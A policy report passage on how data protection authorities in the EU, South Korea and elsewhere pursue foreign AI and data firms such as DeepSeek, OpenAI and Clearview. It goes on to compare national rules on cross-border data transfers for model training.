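Soon after Italy acted, the authorities in Ireland, France and Croatia asked DeepSeek for information or said that they would. Consumer organisations complained in Belgium, Portugal and Spain, and several German authorities opened a coordinated investigation. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the remit of its ChatGPT task force to include coordinating cases about other AI services.

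DeepSeek has no lead authority in the EU, so each national authority has to build its own case. A dozen were still investigating in June 2026, according to AI-Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?*. None appears to have fined DeepSeek by early December.

Some authorities warned users directly. Poland's authority recommended "extreme caution", and Luxembourg's advised people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online service. The chair of the Dutch authority pointed out that people who upload somebody else's data may send it to China without that person's knowledge. Regulators can issue such warnings without DeepSeek's cooperation, but the warnings help only if users read them, and they leave users to manage a risk that the law makes the company responsible for.

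Greece's data protection authority got the quickest result. DeepSeek had launched without the EU representative that Article 27 requires. On 21 May 2025 the authority ordered it to appoint one, and a week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

Christakis and Raj conclude that authorities may have more success enforcing duties that a company has either met or not met. The Greek order was also easy to obey, because hiring a representative does not require a company to move a server or retrain a model. DeepSeek still stores Europeans' data in China.

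Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the Garante fined another company, Character Technologies, €158,000 in July 2026, partly for appointing a representative late. The American company is behind the chatbot service Character.AI. The Garante also found fault with the company's privacy notice and its protection of minors.

### Berlin's appeal to the app stores

The Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, could have fined DeepSeek when it did not comply with her May 2025 request, but she decided against it because she could not enforce a penalty in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

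She turned instead to Apple and Google, which, unlike DeepSeek, have a great deal to lose in the EU. On 27 June 2025 her office sent notices to the Irish companies that run their European app stores, reporting DeepSeek's app as illegal content. She coordinated the step with three other German authorities.

#### How an Article 16 notice works

The Digital Services Act is the EU law on online platforms' responsibility for what other people post or sell through them. Article 16 requires hosting services, including app stores, to let anyone report content as illegal. The service must consider the report carefully and decide what to do, but it does not have to remove anything.

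A notice can still put pressure on a platform. Platforms are normally not liable for illegal content that they do not know about, but a platform could become liable if it ignores a notice about content that a diligent platform could recognise as illegal "without a detailed legal examination".

The definition of illegal content is broad enough to include an app whose operation breaks EU law, so Berlin's approach was legally arguable. But the alleged breach was far from obvious, because Apple's reviewers would have had to decide the disputed question of whether direct collection is a transfer, and assess Chinese surveillance law, to confirm it.

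Apple and Google both declined to remove the app, and it was still in their German stores in January 2026.

#### The case for a binding order

Christakis thinks Berlin used the wrong tool. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that a non-binding notice leaves private companies to judge a complicated privacy dispute. An app could also be removed in one member state but stay available in another, even though no authority had made a decision that anyone could appeal.

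He would keep the GDPR's ordinary powers for companies that have an EU presence or cooperate. For a company that has no EU presence and does not cooperate, he proposes an order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act as a last resort. Such an order comes from a court or an administrative authority and must give reasons, specify where it applies and explain how to challenge it. An app store would then carry out a public decision that the authority would have to defend.

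This is better because a court should correct Kamp if her theory about transfers is wrong, and Apple is poorly placed to do so. But Article 9 mainly regulates the form and handling of orders, so a data protection authority's power to issue one must come from another EU or national law. The GDPR lets Kamp ban DeepSeek's processing, but an app store that distributes the app is not obviously a controller or processor of users' prompts. Berlin might therefore need a new power, or a court willing to make the order, before it could follow his advice.

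Removing an app would also leave the website accessible, but it would make the service harder to find, which could matter a good deal to a company that depends on new users.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea in January 2025 with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English, no age check and no way for users to keep their prompts out of training. The country's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), contacted the company by email because it had no representative in South Korea.

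DeepSeek admitted that it had not properly considered Korean law. On 15 February it stopped new downloads at the regulator's request, although existing users could continue. It then fixed the problems one at a time:

- By late February it had appointed a local representative.
- On 17 March it gave users a way to opt out of training.
- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology.

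Finally, the regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompt content it had already transferred to a cloud company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek said it had used the company for security and to improve the service, but the PIPC saw no need to send it the full content of prompts. The app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension, and the PIPC planned to inspect DeepSeek's compliance at least twice a year.

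Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for why DeepSeek responded differently to regulators in Korea and in Europe. Korea's regulator, the PIPC, had a reputation for tough enforcement because, in a case about the payment company Kakao Pay, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea also had stricter rules on local representatives, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one.

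Korea's rule on representatives is the weakest of the three explanations. Korea strengthened the rule in April 2025, after DeepSeek had appointed its representative, and the stricter version concerns foreign companies that already have a business unit in the country. The other two explanations are plausible, but DeepSeek has not said how it weighed these markets.

What each regulator asked for may matter as much. The PIPC wanted a translated policy, an age check, an opt-out and an end to one unnecessary disclosure, and DeepSeek could do all of this without leaving China. Berlin objected to data being stored in China at all, which DeepSeek could hardly fix without building a separate service for Europe. When the Greek authority asked for something easy, DeepSeek complied there too.

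DeepSeek has made other small changes for Europeans. In February 2025 it added a European section to its privacy policy, which now also lets EU users opt out of having their data used for training. Christakis notes that authorities may find it hard to check whether the company honours that choice. DeepSeek has not offered to store Europeans' data in Europe or explained what access Chinese authorities have to it.

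Korea therefore got a faster and more orderly result, but it did not protect personal data from access by the Chinese state. A European regulator that regards such access as the main danger could not have accepted the same terms.

### OpenAI's cooperation with Italy, and the fine it escaped

OpenAI also had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 the service suffered a data breach, and ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante suspended the ban on condition that the company made changes.

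Within weeks, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system. It had a commercial reason to move quickly because it had started selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February. The company may also have expected other countries to copy the ban, since several authorities were opening investigations.

The formal case took much longer. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis before it began training its models, had told people too little about the processing, had failed to report the breach to the Garante and had not checked users' ages. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

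A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 and released the guarantee, so OpenAI does not have to pay, although some web pages still list the fine as in force.

#### Why the court annulled the fine

The court based its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), only on which authority was competent and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its formal charges. The court held that the Commission was the lead authority from then on and that the Garante should have handed over the case.

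The Garante had sent Ireland only the breaches it considered ongoing. It kept those that had ended, because OpenAI had committed them when every authority in the EU was still competent. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company sets up its main establishment before a final decision. It also thought competence should not depend on a debate about whether each breach had ended.

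*Establish, Then Escape?* criticises the ruling for leaving a gap. If Ireland had no connection with OpenAI when the breaches took place, it may have no power to punish them, and the court has now excluded Italy as well. DeepSeek could exploit this by opening an EU subsidiary shortly before an authority fined it. On the court's reasoning, every other pending national case would then have to stop.

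It is uncertain whether this gap exists. The EDPB opinion refers to transferring the case, which makes sense only if the new lead authority can decide it. A company that opened an EU establishment to exploit the gap would also acquire a regulator and assets in the EU, making it easier to punish for anything it did afterwards. This seems unattractive for a company that now ignores European fines. It would be more attractive to one that wants to establish itself in the European market and avoid punishment for its conduct at launch.

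The ruling does not prevent emergency bans like the one in 2023. The court acknowledged that Article 66 lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures even when another authority leads. Regulators therefore keep the power that led to changes in ChatGPT, even though the ruling overturned the only final decision against its launch. In March 2026 the Garante was still considering whether to appeal, and no later ruling appears to have restored the fine.

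### Clearview's unpaid fines

While the British courts are still considering whether UK law covers Clearview, four EU authorities have already decided that the GDPR does.

| Authority | Year | Amount | Known payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | None |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France, for ignoring its earlier order | 2023 | €5.2 million | None |
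| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | None |

These penalties total €95.7 million. Each authority could fine Clearview only on behalf of people in its own country, according to heise online's *Clearview*. The Dutch authority also issued four orders to end the violations, with further penalties of more than €5 million if Clearview disobeyed.

Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and can no longer appeal against it, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). The Dutch authority therefore has a final decision, which Ireland does not have against TikTok. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported that Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable". He has so far been right about enforcement, as the authority has not collected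 any money.

Clearview has been more responsive in the United States, where it could not ignore a court in the way it ignores the Garante. In June 2024 it agreed to settle privacy lawsuits in Illinois, without admitting liability, in a deal that lawyers estimated could be worth more than $50 million, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). The claimants were to receive a stake in the company instead of an ordinary cash payment, so European regulators might struggle to collect €95.7 million even with American help.

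#### Going after the customers

A European authority can easily act against a European organisation that uses an unlawful foreign service. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview itself, it also warned Dutch organisations that they may not use the company's services and threatened those that did with "hefty fines", according to Out-Law's *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*.

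This seems to have worked, if Clearview's claim to have no customers in the EU is accurate. But it has not protected the people in the database, because Clearview can copy a Dutch woman's photograph and sell searches to an American police force without dealing with anyone in the Netherlands.

Regulators can act against the company's customers in the EU, which works better for business software than for consumer use. If a French insurer put callers' transcripts into DeepSeek's chatbot, France's CNIL could order the insurer to stop and fine it in France. DeepSeek would lose the customer and stop receiving its data. This method does not reach consumers who use the chatbot for private purposes.

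#### Going after the executives

Aleid Wolfsen, the chair of the Dutch data protection authority, announced in 2024 that the authority would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. He argued that directors are liable if they know the company is breaking the GDPR, have the power to stop it and choose not to. The authority does not appear to have announced a result.

In October 2025 Max Schrems's organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. The GDPR leaves member states free to create criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some deliberate breaches. There is no public sign of charges so far.

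A personal fine would be as hard to collect as one against the company if the director's money is in the United States. A criminal case is a greater threat, because an executive facing an arrest warrant could not safely travel to Europe. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, and the executive could argue that the company's lawyers had advised in good faith that the GDPR did not apply. The British litigation makes that defence more credible, because one tribunal ruled for Clearview before another reversed the decision.

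Both ideas depend on the executives wanting something from Europe. Executives of a company that hopes to expand, raise money or attend conferences there have more to lose than those of a Chinese laboratory with a free app.

### Did the measures limit DeepSeek's use?

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation at least partly held DeepSeek back in the West but did not do so worldwide. They cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek's market share remained low in Europe and North America but reached 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. They also cite a US government evaluation that found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose 960% in the nine months after the company released its R1 model in January 2025.

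The 960% figure is poor evidence of what the measures against the chatbot achieved. It counts downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, not people using DeepSeek's app. These downloads could rise even if every European stopped using the chatbot, and the Italian ban and Berlin's notices were not meant to prevent them. The increase is also measured from a period before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

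Low use in the West is better evidence, but data protection authorities may not have caused it. Use was also low in the United States, which had no general ban on DeepSeek's chatbot and no equivalent of the Garante's order. Many American government bodies banned the app from official devices, which may have put off other users. Americans and Europeans could also choose among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other services they already knew.

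DeepSeek's high shares elsewhere have other explanations, several of which Christakis and Raj give. DeepSeek is free, some Chinese phones come with it, and American services are restricted in countries such as Russia, Belarus and Cuba. An order from Rome could probably not have changed any of this. The figures are also Microsoft's estimates, and Microsoft sells competing products.

A better test of Italy's ban on DeepSeek would compare Italy with Spain and France, where people had similar alternatives and read similar warnings but no authority had banned the service. If the ban worked, use should have fallen further in Italy after January 2025. Christakis and Raj report no such comparison. Even this comparison could not fully separate the effect of the ban from that of DeepSeek's decision to withdraw its app, although the company made that decision only after the Garante had started asking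 questions.

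## How do other countries regulate the same flows?

A machine-learning company that complies with the GDPR may still break the export rules of another country whose residents' data it uses. The United Kingdom and Brazil follow the European model fairly closely. South Korea relies more on consent, and China requires government clearance for large data exports. The United States has a security rule that restricts data exports to any of six countries.

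| | Foreign companies covered | Usual conditions for export | When using a foreign cloud counts as an export |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Those that target people in the UK or monitor them there | Government approval of the destination, or safeguards that the exporter has assessed | If the provider is established abroad, wherever its servers are |
| China | Those that serve people in China or analyse their activities | Security assessment, standard contract or certification | If the data goes abroad or people abroad can open it |
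| South Korea | Those that target people in Korea or affect them | Consent, disclosure, certification or recognition of the destination | If a company abroad stores or processes the data |
| Brazil | Those that serve people in Brazil or use data collected there | Recognition of the destination, or standard clauses | If a company abroad receives the data |
| United States (security rule) | Mainly US persons, but also foreigners who cause them to break the rule | None for most countries; bans or security requirements for six | If a "covered person" can gain access |

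### United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on foreign companies when it left the EU, but has since rewritten the chapter on transfers. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose transfer rules took effect on 5 February 2026, lets the government approve a destination if protection there is "not materially lower" than in the UK. Exporters that rely on contracts or other safeguards must apply a similar test themselves, "acting reasonably and proportionately" given the nature and volume of the data. A shop that sends a few hundred order queries abroad could therefore make a shorter assessment than an insurer that sends 200,000 transcripts.

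Freshfields finds it unclear how this standard differs from essential equivalence, which does not require identical protection either. The difference is clearer in the Act's list of factors, which requires the minister to consider whether the destination has an authority that enforces data protection and what powers it has, but does not mention the authority's independence. *Trump v. Slaughter* should therefore threaten a British approval of the United States less than it threatens the EU's. The minister may also consider the desirability of making transfers easier.

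The UK regulator, the ICO, revised its guidance in January 2026 (*A guide to international transfers*, 2026). Under the ICO's *Are we making a restricted transfer*, a London insurer makes no restricted transfer if it contracts with a cloud provider's British subsidiary, even if the servers are in Virginia, but it does make one if it contracts with the American parent, even if the servers are in London. If the subsidiary brings in its parent as a sub-processor, the subsidiary "initiates" that transfer and must comply with the transfer rules, even if the files go straight from the insurer to the parent.

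The guidance also answers three questions that are disputed or open in the EU:

- An employee who opens the company's files while working abroad does not cause a transfer. This would seem to cover an engineer in Bangalore whom the British subsidiary employed directly.
- A British processor that returns data to its foreign client makes no transfer, whereas the EDPB says that a Spanish one does.
- Coded data remains personal data when it goes to a processor, whoever holds the key, so a British insurer could not avoid the transfer rules by replacing callers' names with codes.

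The European Commission examined the new Act before renewing its adequacy decision for the UK. In June 2025 it extended the old decision by six months to allow time for this (European Commission, 2025). On 19 December it adopted *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) and a separate decision on police data (Wahl, *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, 2026). Both decisions run until 27 December 2031. If the UK used its new test to approve a country that the EU would reject, Europeans' data could reach that country through the UK, and the Commission would have reason to reconsider the decisions before they expire.

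### China

China's main privacy statute is the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021; translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). Article 3 covers foreign companies that provide products or services to people in China or analyse their activities. The State Council's regulations on network data security, *网络数据安全管理条例*, add liability for processing abroad that harms China's national security or public interest.

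An exporter has three routes: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient, or certification by an approved body. The choice depends mostly on how many people's data the exporter has sent abroad since 1 January, as the thresholds in Hao (2024), *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, show:

- Exports of non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people need none of the three.
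- Exports of non-sensitive data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or of sensitive data on fewer than 10,000, need the standard contract or certification.
- Larger exports need a security assessment, which is valid for three years.

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment regardless of how many people's data they export. The routes do not apply to exports necessary to carry out a contract with the individual (such as a hotel booking), manage staff across borders or respond to an emergency. Free-trade zones can list the data that needs clearance and let companies there export the rest without the routes.

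Article 39 of China's PIPL also requires the exporter to name the foreign recipient and obtain the individual's "separate consent". Article 13 waives consent where another ground applies, such as a contract, and this waiver arguably covers exports too. An international hotel group based in France lost a case on this point in the Guangzhou Internet Court, which released its judgment in autumn 2024. According to Li's *First case on PIPL's extraterritorial scope highlights key compliance priorities*, a guest sued because the group had passed personal data to third parties outside China without separate consent, and the group had to apologise.

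The 2024 filing guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counts remote access from abroad as an export. It also counts processing abroad that falls under Article 3 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which seems to include a foreign chatbot that collects prompts directly from users in China. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat direct collection as a transfer. In China, the exporter must satisfy the state as well as protect the individual, so it matters less whether a second company exists to sign a contract.

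Recent penalties concern exporters that went beyond what the CAC had approved. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) reports that on 13 June 2026 the Shanghai regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.47 million) against a leading online travel platform. In an earlier case, the CAC allowed a hotel management company to export reservation data, except for some fields it considered unnecessary. The company exported those fields anyway and was fined. A property manager that exported people's financial account details without using any of the three routes received only a warning. Luo infers that the regulator may regard defying a refusal as worse than never applying. Approval to export bookings for reservations therefore might not cover using them to train a model abroad.

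Article 41 forbids companies to give foreign courts or police any personal data stored in mainland China without the government's approval. (TikTok's difficulty in Ireland was the Chinese state's own access to data.) Article 42 also lets the CAC list a foreign organisation and limit or prohibit the supply of personal data to it.

### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has no express provision on whether it applies abroad. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), considers whether a foreign company offers services to people in Korea, affects them or has an establishment there. In November 2025 the PIPC referred the foreign operator of an online wiki to law enforcement after the operator refused to supply documents because it claimed Korean law did not apply to it.

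Korean law counts storing data abroad or having a foreign company process it as a transfer, according to Prighter's *Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information*. An exporter may transfer data with the individual's separate consent, under a statute or treaty, to a certified recipient, or to a destination recognised by the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). It can also use a foreign cloud without consent if it needs the service to perform its contract with the individual and discloses the details, for example in its privacy policy.

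The exemption for contracts would not help a cloud provider that wanted to train its own model. The PIPC applied a similar distinction in January 2025 when it penalised the payment company Kakao Pay. Kakao Pay had sent Alipay, a payment company in Singapore, data on all its users so that Alipay could build a model predicting whether a customer had enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. It then sent data on about 40 million people, including Android users, every day for almost five years without proper consent. According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay had to pay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million), and Apple had to pay 2.4 billion won for not telling users about Alipay's role. The PIPC also ordered Alipay to destroy the model. The EDPB has said that European authorities could also order a model's destruction in some cases.

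The PIPC can order an exporter to suspend transfers if it breaks the transfer rules, or if poor protection abroad has harmed people or is very likely to. The exporter has seven days to object, according to Prighter's *Orders to Suspend Cross-Border Transfers of Personal Information*. The PIPC can therefore act before harm occurs, though secret access by a foreign government may be hard to prove. The PIPC settled its case against DeepSeek by negotiation.

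Korea has increased its penalties while making training easier. On 11 September 2026 the maximum penalty rose from 3% to 10% of revenue for repeated violations and for some violations that affect at least 10 million people, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea*. Many penalties are far smaller than the maximum. In June the PIPC fined the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb 210 million won ($136,000) for sending order data to a foreign exchange other than the one its users had agreed to, according to MLex's *Bithumb crypto exchange fined in South Korea over illegal cross-border data transfers* (2026).

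On 20 August 2026 South Korea's National Assembly passed an amendment that lets companies reuse lawfully collected data to develop AI, subject to safeguards and the PIPC's review. According to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), companies can do this when pseudonymised or anonymous data is not good enough, or when the development is in the public interest. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation. It does not appear to change the transfer rules, so a company training a model abroad would still need a separate ground for exporting the data. The PIPC (2026) acknowledges that those rules can obstruct joint research with foreign institutions, even on pseudonymised data, because asking everyone for consent again is impractical.

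### Brazil

Brazil had firmer rules than India in 2026. India's 2023 statute lets companies send personal data to any country the government has not restricted, and the rules it issued in November 2025 gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties.

Brazil's General Data Protection Law applies to processing in Brazil, to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there, and to data collected there. Exporters can send data to destinations that the Brazilian authority, the ANPD, has recognised, or rely on safeguards such as standard clauses and corporate rules. The ANPD published its standard clauses in August 2024 and gave companies a year to add them to existing contracts. The parties may not alter the clauses, and the exporter must explain the transfer on its website in plain Portuguese.

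Under the transfer regulation of Brazil's ANPD, "international collection", in which a company abroad obtains data directly from the individual, is not a transfer. The EDPB takes the same position, but only in guidelines. The Berlin commissioner's argument against DeepSeek would therefore have failed in Brazil unless DeepSeek had passed the data to someone else.

In July 2024 the ANPD also ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. It lifted the ban at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform users, make it easier to object, and leave out the data of people under 18 for the time being. The order applied regardless of where Meta trained its models, because people in Brazil had supplied the data.

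### The United States' security rule

The United States has no general law on exporting personal data, but a Justice Department rule in force since 8 April 2025 restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also restricts access by "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries or at least half owned by such companies, and people who work for them abroad.

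The rule applies above thresholds counted over twelve months: 100 people for human genomic data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial data and 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers. It bans sales of such data to covered persons, as well as most deals that give them access to bulk genomic data. It allows supplier, employment and investment agreements if the American side follows government security requirements designed to keep covered persons from reading the data. Since October 2025 companies making such agreements have also needed a compliance programme and annual audits.

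An American hospital could use a German cloud service without restriction, but the security requirements would apply if a Chinese group owned half of that service. A company that sells data to other foreign buyers must bar them by contract from reselling it to the six countries.

The American rule covers encrypted data. Unlike the GDPR, it also covers anonymised data and has no exception for consent. The US government worries that an adversary could use a large collection of data to find soldiers or officials, or to train its own systems, and one person's consent does little to reduce that danger.

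One of the rule's examples concerns a chatbot trained in the United States on bulk health data. The chatbot can reproduce that data if users prompt it, and the developer licenses the chatbot to covered persons. The Justice Department treats the license as a prohibited sale if the developer knew or should have known that users could extract the data. The EDPB's test for model weights also depends on what people can extract from the model.

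### One model, three laws

Suppose a German company makes glucose monitors for people with diabetes. It has coded records of 300,000 patients in the EU. Its subsidiary in Shanghai has records of 50,000 Chinese patients, and its subsidiary in Boston has records of 40,000 American ones. The company wants to train one model that warns patients before their blood sugar falls too low.

Training in Shanghai is the worst choice. The American records exceed the threshold for health data, and the codes do not exempt them from the rule. The Boston subsidiary could give its Shanghai colleagues access only under requirements meant to prevent those colleagues from reading the records. An exemption for business within a corporate group covers activities like payroll, but probably not product development. To send the European records, the company would have to show that Chinese law does not undermine their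 protection, which TikTok failed to do.

The company might also have trouble getting the data out of China again. Article 4 of the provisions that Hao translates lets a company bring foreign data to China for processing and export it without clearance, but only if nobody adds Chinese personal data in the process. The company would lose that exemption if it pooled the three sets of records.

The company could send the European records to Boston under the Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses. The Chinese records would be harder to move. They contain sensitive data on five times the number of people that triggers a security assessment, so the Shanghai subsidiary would need the CAC's approval and probably each patient's separate consent. The CAC might block the export of some measurements the model needs. Even if it approved the whole transfer, engineers in Shanghai could not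 freely open the combined data, because it would include the American records.

Germany is the most practical place for joint training. The European records can stay there, and the American rule does not stop Boston from sending its records, though the contract may have to forbid passing them on to China. Exporting the Chinese records would still require the CAC's approval.

If a finished model can reproduce patients' records, sending it to Shanghai may also be a transfer under the GDPR, and the Boston subsidiary could also break the American rule by licensing it there.

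The company would probably do better to train two models. It could train the first in Germany on the European and American records and check that nobody can extract those records from the model. It could then send a copy to Shanghai, fine-tune that copy on the Chinese records and keep it in China. The Chinese patients would benefit from everyone's data, but the German model would not be trained on theirs, so it might work less well for patients of Chinese origin in Europe.

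Even separate models would not prevent a conflict over evidence. If an American patient sued over a missed alarm, a US court could order the company to produce records held in Shanghai. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* notes that a waiver of consent does not satisfy Article 41, which requires the government's approval, not the individual's. If China refused approval, the company would have to disobey either the American court or Chinese law.

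A draft Chinese standard published on 17 June 2026 includes a chapter on conflicts between two governments' demands. It would expect companies to set up procedures for identifying these conflicts and assign staff to deal with them, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The standard is only a recommendation, though regulators often use it as a benchmark (Li and Zhou, 2026, *China proposes significant amendments to the national standard on personal information protection*). Better procedures would warn a company of a conflict earlier, but could not make the demands compatible.

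### What international agreements have solved

Mutual recognition is the best transfer mechanism where it is available. Brazil and the EU recognised each other's data protection in January 2026. The EU recognised Korea's in 2021, and Korea recognised the EU's in September 2025, in its first adequacy decision. A Korean hospital can therefore send data to a German model developer without asking each patient to consent to the transfer, unless another law requires the data to stay in Korea. Korea's medical law, for example, forbids storing electronic medical records abroad, according to Chambers. Recognition does not provide a legal basis for training, and each decision covers transfers in only one direction between two places. No decision covers China, and the EU's decision for the United States is under challenge.

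Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a company can get a certificate that several countries can recognise. An approved body checks the company's practices against common requirements. In 2022, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others set up the forum that runs the scheme, building on an older Asia-Pacific system. Japan and Singapore accept certification as a basis for some transfers. Certification spares companies some repeated checks and helps customers compare foreign suppliers.

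The certificate does not replace the GDPR's transfer tools. The EU's 2019 adequacy decision for Japan excludes the older system as a ground for sending Europeans' data onward, because that system does not bind the exporter and the recipient to each other. China is not a member, and no certificate exempts a company from the American security rule. Regulators in the region can also ask each other for information and investigate jointly under an arrangement that Korea joined in 2020, according to Jo's *Personal Information Protection Commission Joins APEC Privacy Enforcement Arrangement*. This helps them establish what a foreign company did, but they still need a way to collect any fine.

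Trade agreements mainly restrict rules that force companies to keep data or servers in a country. The EU-UK trade agreement forbids such rules but lets each side keep its privacy rules on transfers, as long as those privacy rules leave companies some general way to export data. The CPTPP, an Asia-Pacific agreement that the UK joined in December 2024, requires members to allow transfers for business but permits restrictions for legitimate public policy reasons.

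China and South Korea both belong to RCEP, another regional agreement with a similar promise. But each RCEP member may restrict transfers as it considers necessary for its essential security interests, and the other members cannot dispute that decision. In July 2024, more than 80 members of the World Trade Organization published a text they had negotiated on electronic commerce. The United States had already withdrawn its support for binding rules on data flows, and the text left them out.
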